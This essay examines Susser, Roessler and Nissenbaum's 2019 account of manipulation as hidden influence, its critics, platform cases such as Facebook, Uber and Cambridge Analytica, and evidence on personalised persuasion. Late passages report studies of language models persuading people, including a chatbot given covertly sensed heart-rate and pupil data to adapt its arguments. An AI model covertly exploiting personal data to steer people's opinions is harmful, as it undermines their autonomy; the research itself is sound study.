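# Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's "Technology, autonomy, and manipulation" (2019)

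## The paper and its definition of manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* is a June 2019 paper in the journal Internet Policy Review by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, three philosophers who work on privacy and information technology. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence and argues that digital platforms are well suited to it. The paper holds that the main harm is to autonomy, the capacity to make decisions for reasons one recognises and endorses as one's own.

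The paper followed the scandal around Cambridge Analytica, a data firm accused of profiling voters in several countries and playing on their fears with tailored advertisements. Privacy scholars had discussed such practices for years, mostly with commercial advertisers in mind. Susser and colleagues wanted policymakers to be able to recognise these practices, so they kept their focus narrow. Two books of the period had a much wider scope. Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger's *Re-Engineering Humanity* dealt with technology's influence on thought and action in general, and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* dealt with a whole economic order. Susser and colleagues thought such broad concepts were too imprecise to identify a particular abuse.

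Much of the detailed argument is in a longer companion article, *Online Manipulation*, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) wrote for the Georgetown Law Technology Review. Its draft, dated December 2018 and posted the following month, came before the shorter paper. The shorter paper refers readers to the longer article for the full defence, and the longer article is more exact on several points.

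### The definition

The verb "manipulate" has many uses. Surgeons manipulate instruments, and internet trolls try to manipulate the news media. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider only what it means to manipulate a person who is making a decision.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The paper lists three proposals from Robert Noggle's survey of the field. The first treats manipulation as non-rational influence that bypasses a person's deliberation, as subliminal messages are supposed to do. The second treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as in some cases of blackmail, where refusing has bad consequences. The third treats it as trickery, and the stock example is Iago, who leads Shakespeare's Othello along with hints and stokes his jealousy.

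Susser and colleagues borrow from all three but stay closest to trickery. They focus on concealment because "trickery" is a loose word, and concealment gives someone diagnosing a case something definite to look for. The result may not still be a trickery account, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, calls their version "especially influential" but places it among accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason, since an influence that nobody notices never enters conscious deliberation. Trickery accounts normally require the manipulator to induce something faulty, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion. The hidden-influence account does not, so it also covers people who secretly steer others towards good decisions.

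In full, to manipulate someone is to influence their decision-making intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities.

The definition requires intention because many influences on a choice go unnoticed, and people do not feel manipulated when they learn that the weather affected their mood. They do not expect another person to be secretly interfering, though. The companion article argues that people are entitled to assume they do not live on the set of *The Truman Show*, the film whose hero does not know that his home town is a television production. The influence must also be hidden on purpose, so one that goes unnoticed by accident is not manipulation.

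An influence is covert when the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. The second condition excludes mere inattention, such as that of a shopper who is too distracted to notice an obvious sales pitch but could have spotted it with a moment's thought.

A decision-making vulnerability is anything about how a person makes decisions, or the circumstances they make them in, that others can use to steer them. Nearly everyone shares some vulnerabilities, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first figure they saw (anchoring) or to follow what others do. Other vulnerabilities are specific to one person, such as a particular fear or a debt. Targeting means tailoring influence to the vulnerabilities of the people it is meant for.

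According to the companion article, only intention and hiddenness are strictly necessary for manipulation, although the one-sentence definition reads as though every element were required. Exploiting vulnerabilities is how manipulators impose a hidden influence. Targeting makes manipulation worse but isn't essential, so a hidden influence that reaches a million people in identical form still counts.

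In the companion article, Susser and colleagues add that manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that it takes place only if the attempt actually affects the target's decision. Deception is similar, since a lie deceives only if the victim comes to believe it. Proving manipulation would require evidence about the influencer's intentions and the target's thinking, and evidence about the target's thinking is often unavailable. Susser and colleagues therefore turn to manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they succeed in a given case. This notion is more useful to a regulator, because an investigator can examine a strategy without establishing what each target was thinking.

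### Persuasion and coercion

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use "persuasion" in the narrow sense of offering reasons that a person can consider and evaluate. Coercion means leaving a person only one acceptable option. Persuasion is almost always morally acceptable and coercion almost never is, but both are done openly.

The companion article illustrates this with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can argue that customers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn the staff more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. The argument changes how the staff see their options and the pay changes the options themselves, but both are persuasion because the staff can still decline. Finally, she can threaten their jobs or, in the extreme version, put a gun to their heads, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The staff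 still know what is happening and could explain afterwards why they stayed late. Coercion depends on this understanding, since a threat that the target does not grasp gives no motive to comply.

Manipulation interferes with how a person makes a decision. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum write that coerced people feel used, while manipulated people feel played, because they look back and find that they did not understand their own motives. Whether someone has been manipulated depends on whether they were aware of the influence, and has little to do with whether they responded rationally. A person can give in to an irrational but open appeal without being manipulated, and can be manipulated while reasoning flawlessly from premises that the manipulator planted.

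### Deception and nudging

Someone who wants their partner to clean the house might lie that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a rational decision to clean, based on a false belief. Susser and colleagues treat this sort of deception as a special case of manipulation, one of several ways to exert a hidden influence. Other ways don't require a falsehood. In the companion article's example, one person in an arguing couple still feels guilty about something unrelated from the week before, and the other mentions it in passing to wear down their resistance. A manipulator can also frame true information so that it invites the wrong conclusion.

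The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation and deception are more closely linked than this, because anyone who hides their aims or methods misleads the target about them, which is deception in a broad sense. If he is right, deception is merely one species of manipulation only in the narrow sense of planting false beliefs. This doesn't by itself undermine the definition, but it means that any case of manipulation without deception in the broad sense also counts against the claim that manipulation must be hidden.

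Nudging is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for a deliberate change to choice architecture that steers people without forbidding options or changing their costs much. Choice architecture is the setting in which a person chooses, including the selection, order and presentation of the options. Thaler and Sunstein argue that whoever designs such a setting cannot avoid influencing people and may as well do it for their good. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger in a packed subway car, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

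For Susser and colleagues, whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a vulnerability or tries to correct one. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, since shoppers can see them, know what they are for, and think more carefully because of them. A cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level is "plausibly manipulative", since the arrangement is meant to work outside the diner's awareness and relies on a bias in how people choose. The companion article adds a case in between. Minnesota told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping to get the others to pay. The statement was true, but its purpose may have been hidden, depending on how the state put it.

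An influence can meet one of these two tests without meeting the other. A hidden nudge that corrects a bias exploits nothing, but it would still be manipulation if hiddenness is enough, as it is in the companion article's formal definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm, which suggests that they would count this nudge as manipulation. Their discussion of nudges should be clearer on this point, because many public-health nudges fit the description.

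Calling the cafeteria manipulative doesn't settle whether it should rearrange its shelves. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is always harmful because it interferes with how a person decides, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm. Their clearest example is manipulating someone when that is the only way to save the person's life.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum see a problem in Sunstein's definition, which calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity for reflection. Deciding how much is sufficient requires a value judgment. Sunstein also accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if it was justified, they reply, then the kidnapper's capacity for reflection was engaged as much as it should have been, so by Sunstein's definition the kidnapper was not manipulated.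 If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, one can decide whether it occurred before deciding whether it was right.

### Whether manipulation can be open

Most criticism of the definition concerns covertness. People ordinarily call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, and these are hard to miss.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels the trip. Another philosopher, Moti Gorin, gives a nastier example. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, all without hiding his aim. After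 a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion.

Susser and colleagues deny that either is a case of manipulation, and they defend this with two examples about martinis. In the first, you love martinis but should not drink, and your friends parade the finest ones in front of you. If you cannot resist, they have coerced you; if you can resist but give in, they have persuaded you with bad reasons. Either way, you knew what they were doing and could weigh it or guard against it, as with any other temptation. In the second, your friends know that you worry about your weight. They quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. These friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that the decision was the better one. Because their influence was secret, it did not become part of your own deliberation,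 as a known influence does.

The second martini example is convincing, but the treatment of the first is weaker because it classes every open influence as either persuasion or coercion. Gorin's colleague makes no threat and removes no option, and staying sober remains acceptable throughout, so his influence is not coercion by the authors' own account. Nor is it persuasion, if persuasion means respectfully offering reasons. The shorter paper suggests that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually manipulators who have failed to hide what they are doing. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it cannot be true of Gorin's colleague, who makes no secret of his intentions.

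Knowing about an influence may also protect people less than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suppose. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketer approaching 30 who has no plans for children. She starts to see advertisements for baby products, understands exactly why, and tries to ignore them, but begins to have doubts anyway. In the 2022 essay collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk note that a defender of the definition could distinguish kinds of awareness. A person might know in the abstract that a platform is influencing them but fail to notice it while absorbed in the feed. This distinction would let the definition cover Zaire's case, but it would make "hidden" harder to apply.

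Sunstein had already complained that the definition of manipulation as hidden influence was hard to apply. Must a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychological mechanism that makes them effective, or else be guilty of hidden influence? The companion article answers that people never see everything that influences them, and they manage because they can rely on reasonable assumptions. The average smoker can tell that health officials want to discourage smoking and are using disgust and fear to do it. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would switch from cigarettes to drink, the influence would be hidden, because it would defeat an assumption people normally rely on.

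This is a good answer to the cigarette case, but it ties hiddenness to what ordinary people know and expect, which changes over time. The same targeted advertisement may be hidden from someone who has never heard of targeting but not from Zaire, and a practice could stop being manipulative merely because it became widely known.

Klenk objects to a related consequence. If manipulation must be hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride has prevented manipulation from occurring. Whether the buyer was manipulated then depends on his alertness or luck, when it should depend on what the salesman did. Victims might even seem at fault for not noticing, and governments could conclude that they should educate the public, which is easier than restraining manipulators.

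The objection counts against the success concept, on which the salesman who fails has not manipulated anyone. It has much less force against manipulative practices, which depend on what the influencer was trying to do. Klenk considers whether the definition could require only attempted covertness, and says that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this option. But the shorter paper calls attempted covertness central to manipulation in the same passage where it reserves the word "manipulation" for attempts that succeed.

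Paul Ohm offers a more modest defense of the definition in his review of the companion article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He concedes that people may well feel manipulated by someone acting in plain sight, but he values the restriction to hidden influence because it separates one kind of objectionable influence from the rest, so that law can deal with it. If the definition is treated this way, as a decision about how to use a word, Barnhill's and Gorin's cases do not refute it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum make the stronger claim that those cases are not manipulation at all.

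### Careless or indifferent influence

Klenk's own account does not require concealment. On this account, a person acts manipulatively if they use a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. A salesman may sincerely believe that a car suits the customer and still manipulate, if he picks his pitch without caring whether it shows the customer why the car suits them. Reminders from a meditation app are manipulative if the designers chose them simply to increase use, but not if they chose them because the reminders show users a reason to meditate.

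Klenk first described manipulation as "careless" influence. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, changed the word to "indifferent" because "careless" made readers picture somebody lazy, when the typical manipulator plans with great care. The test in the later version is whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of means. This version no longer requires anyone to intend the influence, so it can apply to software.

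Gorin's colleague and the advertisers who pursue Zaire are clearly indifferent in this sense, and Klenk's account handles such cases better. Klenk says it also covers the guilt trip, but this is less certain. Mike believes his daughter ought to feel guilty. Her parents' fear is also arguably a reason for her to stay at home, and Mike does give her that reason when he complains.

The hidden-influence account is stronger when someone influences people secretly but gives them good reasons. The friends who post articles about calories may have chosen them because they set out reasons not to drink. Klenk's test would not count that as manipulation, yet most people would feel manipulated if they found out. The hidden-influence account also easily covers framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it with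 explaining why these threaten autonomy, since people can't critically reflect on influences they don't consciously notice. The account also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, whereas Klenk accepts that coercion may be a form of manipulation.

Klenk's account is also very broad, and it makes many ordinary sales manipulative, since sellers seldom choose their methods to show buyers what reasons they have. Klenk replies that "manipulative" need not mean "wrong". That is consistent, but a policymaker would then need a second test to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. In 2024 Klenk still listed excessive breadth as a key challenge, with generative AI as the example. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have the opposite problem. Their category is narrow enough to legislate about, but it excludes Gorin's colleague.

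## How surveillance and adaptive platforms make manipulation easier

People secretly influenced each other long before the internet, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum need to explain what information technology adds. They start from Joel Rudinow's 1978 remark about the limits manipulators face. Rudinow thought that manipulators seldom get far by playing on weaknesses alone, because people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves, and few manipulators know many people well enough to discover them. Most therefore have to deceive people too. Susser and colleagues reply that technology has since removed these limits.

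Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that surveillance reveals people's vulnerabilities and digital platforms make it easy to exploit them. People also pay so little attention to familiar devices that they often don't notice the influence.

### Surveillance, platforms and inattention

Nearly everything people do online leaves a record, and so do many things they do offline, such as paying by card or driving past a licence-plate reader. Data collectors combine these records into profiles that can hold thousands of data points about one person. A profile may show how strongly someone is prone to a common bias, or reveal personal circumstances such as a health crisis or a desperate need for money. A bank could use such profiles to advertise high-interest loans to people in financial trouble.

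Companies can infer weaknesses that a user has told no one about by comparing that user with millions of others. In the companion article, Susser and colleagues describe a study in which Kosinski and colleagues inferred people's sexual orientation, political views and drug use from their Facebook "likes" alone. Such inferences are often wrong about individuals, but they let companies get around what Rudinow thought would protect people, which was concealing their weaknesses.

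A manipulator also needs a way to act on this knowledge. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, returns to the cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, and asks what would happen if it rearranged itself for every person who walked in. That would be difficult in a real cafeteria, but websites and apps do it routinely. Susser calls them adaptive choice architectures, because the options and their presentation differ between users and keep changing as the software records each user's responses. Karen Yeung calls this kind of influence a "hypernudge". Unlike an ordinary nudge, which is the same for everyone, a hypernudge is personal, and the software keeps revising it with data about the individual and the wider population. Platforms can also reach people who aren't using them, by sending a notification when they are most likely to give in.

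Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum take an example from Sax and colleagues' work on health apps. When Garmin Connect, an app for fitness trackers, detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline beside a list of ten healthy work habits. One of the "habits" was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

The claim about inattention comes from the philosophy of technology. Martin Heidegger observed that people who are hammering attend to the nail and notice the hammer only when it fails. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think the same is true of phones and apps. They compare these devices to eyeglasses, which people look through and forget, and conclude that influences delivered through them are often hidden.

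This argument is weaker than the other two. Failing to think about a phone is different from being unable to work out what it is doing, and the paper's own definition of covert influence excludes mere inattention. The definition also requires someone to hide the influence on purpose, while designers usually make devices unobtrusive so that they are easy to use. Personalisation is a better reason to think that online influence is hidden. A diner can see everything on the shelf that others are offered, but someone scrolling through a feed sees only their own version and cannot work out by reflection which facts about them produced it.

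### Advertising and the demand for data

Companies built much of this technology to sell advertising. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how Google came to depend on it. Google recorded what people searched for, how they spelled it and how long they stayed on a page, and used this data to improve its search results. Its founders at first refused to rely on advertising, but investors wanted a profitable business, and in the early 2000s Google began to match advertisements to users' recorded behaviour. These advertisements drew the highest response rates and became its main source of revenue. Most free websites and apps now rely on the same kind of advertising.

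This gives companies an ongoing reason to collect more data, which the legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls the "fuel" of online manipulation. In public, they usually say they collect it to personalise their services. In January 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that people who have to see advertisements want relevant ones, so Facebook needs to understand their interests. Susser and colleagues reply that the knowledge a company needs to serve someone's interests also helps it exploit their weaknesses, so personalisation is not a sufficient justification for collecting more data. Zuckerberg's claim about what people want is also doubtful, because Susser and Grimaldi's *Measuring Automated Influence* (2021) cites surveys in which people became uncomfortable with targeted advertising once they learned how it worked.

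Zuboff calls this economic order "surveillance capitalism". The same company may sell a harmless advertisement for a local doctor and one timed to a teenager's low mood. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's narrower concept of manipulation can distinguish the two, and it also applies outside advertising, as when an employer steers its workers through an app. Zard thinks even this concept is too broad, and objects that the companion article groups behavioural advertising with every other form of online manipulation. But a regulator who judges practices one at a time leaves in place the incentive that produces them.

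### Verdicts on Facebook, Uber and Cambridge Analytica

In the companion article, Susser and colleagues judge manipulative practices rather than individual acts of manipulation, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an attempt worked, especially when a platform has influenced millions of people and doesn't share its data. To judge a practice, they ask whether the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a vulnerability and whether it is targeted.

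Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think the case against Facebook is the clearest. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported, based on a leaked strategy document, that Facebook could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The practice described in the report has all three features. A teenager would see the advertisement but would probably not know that a bad mood had triggered it. The paper calls this manipulative "beyond any doubt" and leaves open only whether Facebook did it.

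An example in the shorter paper shows how timing and choice of audience can make an advertisement manipulative. A doctor who advertises contact details on a health website is unlikely to influence anyone covertly. But suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist who advertises only to people suspected of being depressed, and only at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. Even if the wording were identical and entirely true, and some of these people needed a psychiatrist, Susser and colleagues would condemn the campaign because it secretly targets a moment of weakness. This is a demanding standard, since a charity that advertised a crisis line in the same way would also be using a manipulative practice, though the benefit might justify it.

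Uber says that its drivers are independent contractors, so it cannot order them to work longer hours and uses its app to influence them instead. Drivers earn more when demand is high and fares "surge". Uber's heat map used to show the exact surge premium in each area. Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat describe how, in October 2015, Uber removed the prices but kept the colours that drivers had learned to follow, so a driver could travel to a red area with no guarantee of what it would pay. The map also mixed current demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues consider this clearly manipulative. They give no indication that Uber tailored the map to individual drivers, so their verdict rests on Uber misleading drivers about what the colours meant.

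Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are more lenient about automatic queueing, in which Uber offers a driver the next ride before the current one ends. This exploits people's need for time to decide, but drivers can see what is happening, so they may feel pressured without feeling tricked. The paper also argues that Uber was not manipulating drivers when it told those trying to log off that they were, for example, $10 away from making $330. The goal was arbitrary and the message relied on people's preoccupation with goals, but Uber did not hide the pressure or tailor it much. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly tied the goals to the dates when each driver's bills were due.

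The difference between the map and the messages is smaller than these verdicts suggest. A driver who reads the message may not realise that the figure is arbitrary. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer, as they did about cigarette warnings, that drivers need to understand only a message's general purpose, not the psychology behind it. They also mention, without judging it, that some Uber employees adopted female personas when contacting drivers, most of whom were men, because experiments suggested that men would respond better. If the drivers didn't know this, the practice was hidden and exploited a bias, so it should count as manipulative.

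Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum judge Cambridge Analytica's advertising manipulative because voters were unlikely to know that the firm had tailored its advertisements to them, or how. This judgment depends on facts that were uncertain when they wrote. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app in 2014. A few hundred thousand people took it for a few dollars each, and the app also collected data about their Facebook friends, for a total of as many as 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica claimed to have personality profiles of about 220 million American voters, and its chief executive boasted that it could tailor messages to them.

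Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are too confident in some of what they say about Cambridge Analytica. They attribute the phrase about targeting voters' "inner demons" to the firm, but it comes from Christopher Wylie, a co-founder who had become a whistleblower. They also write that it "seems incontrovertible" that the firm's efforts worked at some level, though they later call the extent of the effect a mystery.

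In October 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reported to a parliamentary committee on its investigation, begun in 2017. It found that Cambridge Analytica and its parent group had bought a lot of commercially available data, mostly about US voters, and combined it with Kogan's. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation*, the companies built their models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, handled data poorly, and had employees who worried about their leaders' statements. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* reported that the regulator also concluded Cambridge Analytica was not significantly involved in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

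These findings undermine the firm's boasts more than they do the verdict. A firm can influence people covertly with ordinary tools, which many others can use too. Cobbe (2020), in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, called the firm a distraction from the surveillance business models of Facebook and other platforms.

But effectiveness still matters to whether a practice is manipulative. If fitting messages to personalities never changed anyone's mind, no reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people, so it would not be a manipulative practice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can therefore ignore whether a particular campaign succeeded, but they still need evidence that campaigns of that kind sometimes succeed.

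### Whether personal targeting works

For this evidence the paper cites a 2017 study by Matz and colleagues, who ran Facebook advertisements that reached over 3.5 million people. Susser and Grimaldi report that advertisements matched to personality were nearly 50 per cent more effective than generic ones, but that fewer than 1 per cent of viewers bought anything even when the match was right. The result is also hard to interpret. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used "likes" as a substitute. Facebook's software also helps to decide who in an audience sees an advertisement, and it favours those likely to respond. The people who saw the matched advertisements may therefore have differed from those who saw the others, and the wording may not explain the whole gap.

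Other studies from before language models became widespread had mixed results. Susser and Grimaldi describe an experiment by Zarouali and colleagues, who built a mock social network and found that political advertisements fitted to personality were more persuasive than generic ones. Krotzek found that such advertisements made people feel better about a candidate but no more likely to say they would vote for that candidate. Wrong guesses about voters can reduce support. In a study by Hersh and Schaffner, appeals aimed at born-again Christians gained support among them but lost even more among other voters who saw them.

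The philosopher Dylan White is more sceptical, arguing in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (2024) that targeted advertising mostly fails. White relies heavily on a 2020 book by Tim Hwang. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or fraudulent, and the share of people who click on banners has fallen from 44 per cent in 1994 to less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence against White's main target, the idea that advertisements control people. It is weaker evidence against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who don't claim that anyone loses control entirely. Some of White's figures are also more than ten years old, and even a tiny response rate can mean many people when an advertisement reaches millions.

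Language models argue well and have made it much easier to write a different message for each person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which some debaters received anonymised personal information about their opponents. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had this information. But a model may beat people simply because it argues better, so a fairer test of personalisation compares a personalised message with a good generic one.

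Comparisons of this kind have given mixed results. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each person and found its political messages no more effective on average than a well-written generic message. In another experiment in the survey, ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile, even when readers knew that an AI had written them. Psychological information may be more useful than demographic information, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another review, calls this conclusion premature because the studies differ in many other ways.

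In the donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, much as Hersh and Schaffner had found with voters. A manipulator with an inaccurate profile of someone may therefore do better with a generic appeal.

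A small experiment by Wei, Qu and colleagues, *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), comes closer to what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had in mind. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly, and was instructed to infer their state and adapt to it. While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without it. Across all the conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

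Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The gap in persuasiveness ratings then shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance, but there was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions also shrank. If that held up in a larger study, it would suggest that people can know about an influence and still fail to correct for it. But the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so fatigue or practice might explain the change in ratings. The researchers also removed the instructions to adapt whenever they removed the data. The instructions alone may have caused the difference, perhaps by making the chatbot more assertive, since it asked fewer questions when sensing was on.

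Some online manipulation needs no personal data. "Dark patterns" are interface designs that trick or pressure users, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription if they forget to cancel. Susser and Grimaldi cite a study that found 1,818 instances on about 11,000 shopping websites. They also cite a large controlled experiment in which common dark patterns significantly changed people's choices. Weaknesses that nearly everyone shares may therefore be more useful to a manipulator than the 2019 paper suggests by emphasizing personal ones.

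Susser and Grimaldi's main complaint in 2021 was that researchers mostly measured whether an influence achieved what its designers wanted. They listed other questions that needed systematic study:

- whether people know that they are being targeted, and understand why and how;
- whether the technology seeks out their weaknesses, and how hard its appeals are to resist;
- whether people feel used or exploited when they find out;
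- whether they pay more than other customers, or more often regret what they bought.

The later experiments resolve little of this. Most tailor messages to personality or demographic traits, and sociability or openness to new experiences is not a weakness in the way that debt or depression is. An experimenter could hardly target unsuspecting people when they are most vulnerable, so the practices that worry Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum most are among the hardest to test.

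## The harm to autonomy and the remedies proposed

Susser and colleagues judge an influence by its effect on the autonomy of the person deciding, rather than by what people click or buy, as advertisers do. Their account of autonomy must therefore be one that ordinary, distracted people can meet, since otherwise those people would have no autonomy for manipulation to undermine.

### What autonomy requires

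Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum take their idea of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that people should make their own lives. The idea applies to large choices, such as whether to have children, and to small ones. The paper adds two conditions from the philosopher John Christman, competency and authenticity. Competency means having the mental, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means that people would endorse their values, desires and goals as their own if they reflected on them critically. Someone raised in a cult, for example, might plan skilfully but lack authenticity.

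Critics of such theories object that hardly anyone decides like this, because people act from habit and feeling. The companion article answers that reflection only has to be possible. A commuter who never thinks about why she takes the bus is autonomous if she could give a rough account of her reasons when asked and stand by it. Emotions and convictions also count as part of deliberation.

Autonomy also does not require independence from other people, who teach each person to deliberate and supply many of the options. But if upbringing and culture shape every choice, it is hard to say how a manipulator's influence differs. Susser and colleagues discuss girls who give up on becoming doctors because people tell them that women are better suited to other careers. They reply that online manipulation aims at individuals, using information about each one, and that it is easy to find out who profits.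 This reply depends on targeting, which the article treats as inessential to manipulation. Their definition supplies a better answer. A manipulator steers the choice and hides this on purpose, while a stereotype can do damage without anyone hiding anything.

### From hidden influence to harm

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen and to act for reasons that are not their own. Their best example is native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it. A reader who mistakes an advertisement for news judges it by the wrong standards, so she deliberates badly and may act on reasons she would not endorse. Countdown clocks that hurry shoppers are a weaker example because they are in plain view and, unless the deadline is fake, most shoppers can tell what they are for.

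People who are manipulated may also buy things they don't need or pay too much. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think these losses result from the loss of autonomy, because people who cannot decide for themselves cannot protect their interests. A regulator who looks only at the money would therefore miss the underlying harm. Some economic losses don't depend on a loss of autonomy, however. Susser and Grimaldi report Zarsky's point that targeted advertisements can be costly even when they don't influence anyone's decision, because they irritate people, send them looking for ad blockers and make them distrust sellers.

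Well-meant manipulation is the hardest case for the claim that manipulation harms autonomy. A man who is secretly manipulated into eating better, exercising and working hard is healthier and perhaps richer, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think he has become "opaque to himself". They compare him to a person whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, who would be glad but also confused and suspicious. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the pictures for his own walls even if an art expert would choose better ones.

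Scanlon's remark supports a slightly different point. Someone who openly hires a decorator gives up the choice without being manipulated, whereas the man in the example still chooses but does not understand why. The vanished habit is a closer comparison, but he is confused only if he notices the change. If he never does, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have to say that he is harmed even though he never feels it.

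Some philosophers hold that an influence is manipulative only if the target would otherwise have acted differently. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this condition in the companion article because manipulation interferes with the process of deciding, whatever the outcome, and people would feel estranged from a choice if they learned that someone had secretly driven them to it. This is compatible with the article's view that manipulation must actually affect the decision. For example, a hidden cue might move a shopper to buy shoes that she would have bought the next day anyway. The cue affected how she decided, though not what she bought. She would not have been manipulated if she had never responded to it.

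Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum claim that manipulation "always carries a harm", but not that it is always wrong, since they allow that benefits can outweigh the harm. Even this weaker claim has apparent counterexamples. Jongepier and Klenk cite the philosopher Allen Wood's case of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security remove him. People might well applaud the politician for this. They also mention artists who set out to affect their audience. The heckler case is not a serious problem for the claim, because the politician can be said to have done a small harm to avoid a larger one. Audiences generally expect art to affect them, so the artist's influence is seldom hidden in the relevant sense.

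Susser and colleagues worry about the "banality" of online manipulation, since even a small harm can matter if it happens all day. They borrow a question from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asks what happens to people's self-respect when others steer so many of their choices, even for their own good.

The last step of the argument concerns democracy. People value elections because they believe that voters can make meaningfully independent decisions, which the institutions then register. If hidden influence determines how people vote, the result no longer expresses what they decided. The reasoning is sound but leaves open how many voters a campaign must manipulate before an election loses its authority.

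### Klenk and Hancock's objection

In December 2019 the same journal published a reply. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Online technologies influence their users.
2. Online technologies are manipulative.
3. If an influence is manipulative, it undermines autonomy.
4. So online technologies undermine autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock accept the first premise and attack the third, that manipulation undermines autonomy. This could mean that manipulation always undermines autonomy by definition, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition. It could also mean that manipulation often or mostly undermines autonomy, which has to be checked, like the claim that most bottles are plastic. Klenk and Hancock think the link is of the second kind, and that researchers therefore need evidence that online technology reduces autonomy.

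They read Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum as holding that manipulation necessarily harms autonomy. That reading is fair, but some of their grounds for it are poor. They write that the paper defines manipulation as covert influence that keeps people from slowing down and reflecting. The phrase they quote comes from the paper's remarks on nutrition labels, where it describes what a harmless nudge does. The paper also says only that manipulation "can" lead people to act on reasons that are not their own. Still, if manipulation always carries a harm, and the fundamental harm is to the person's own process of deciding, then it can hardly harm autonomy only some of the time.

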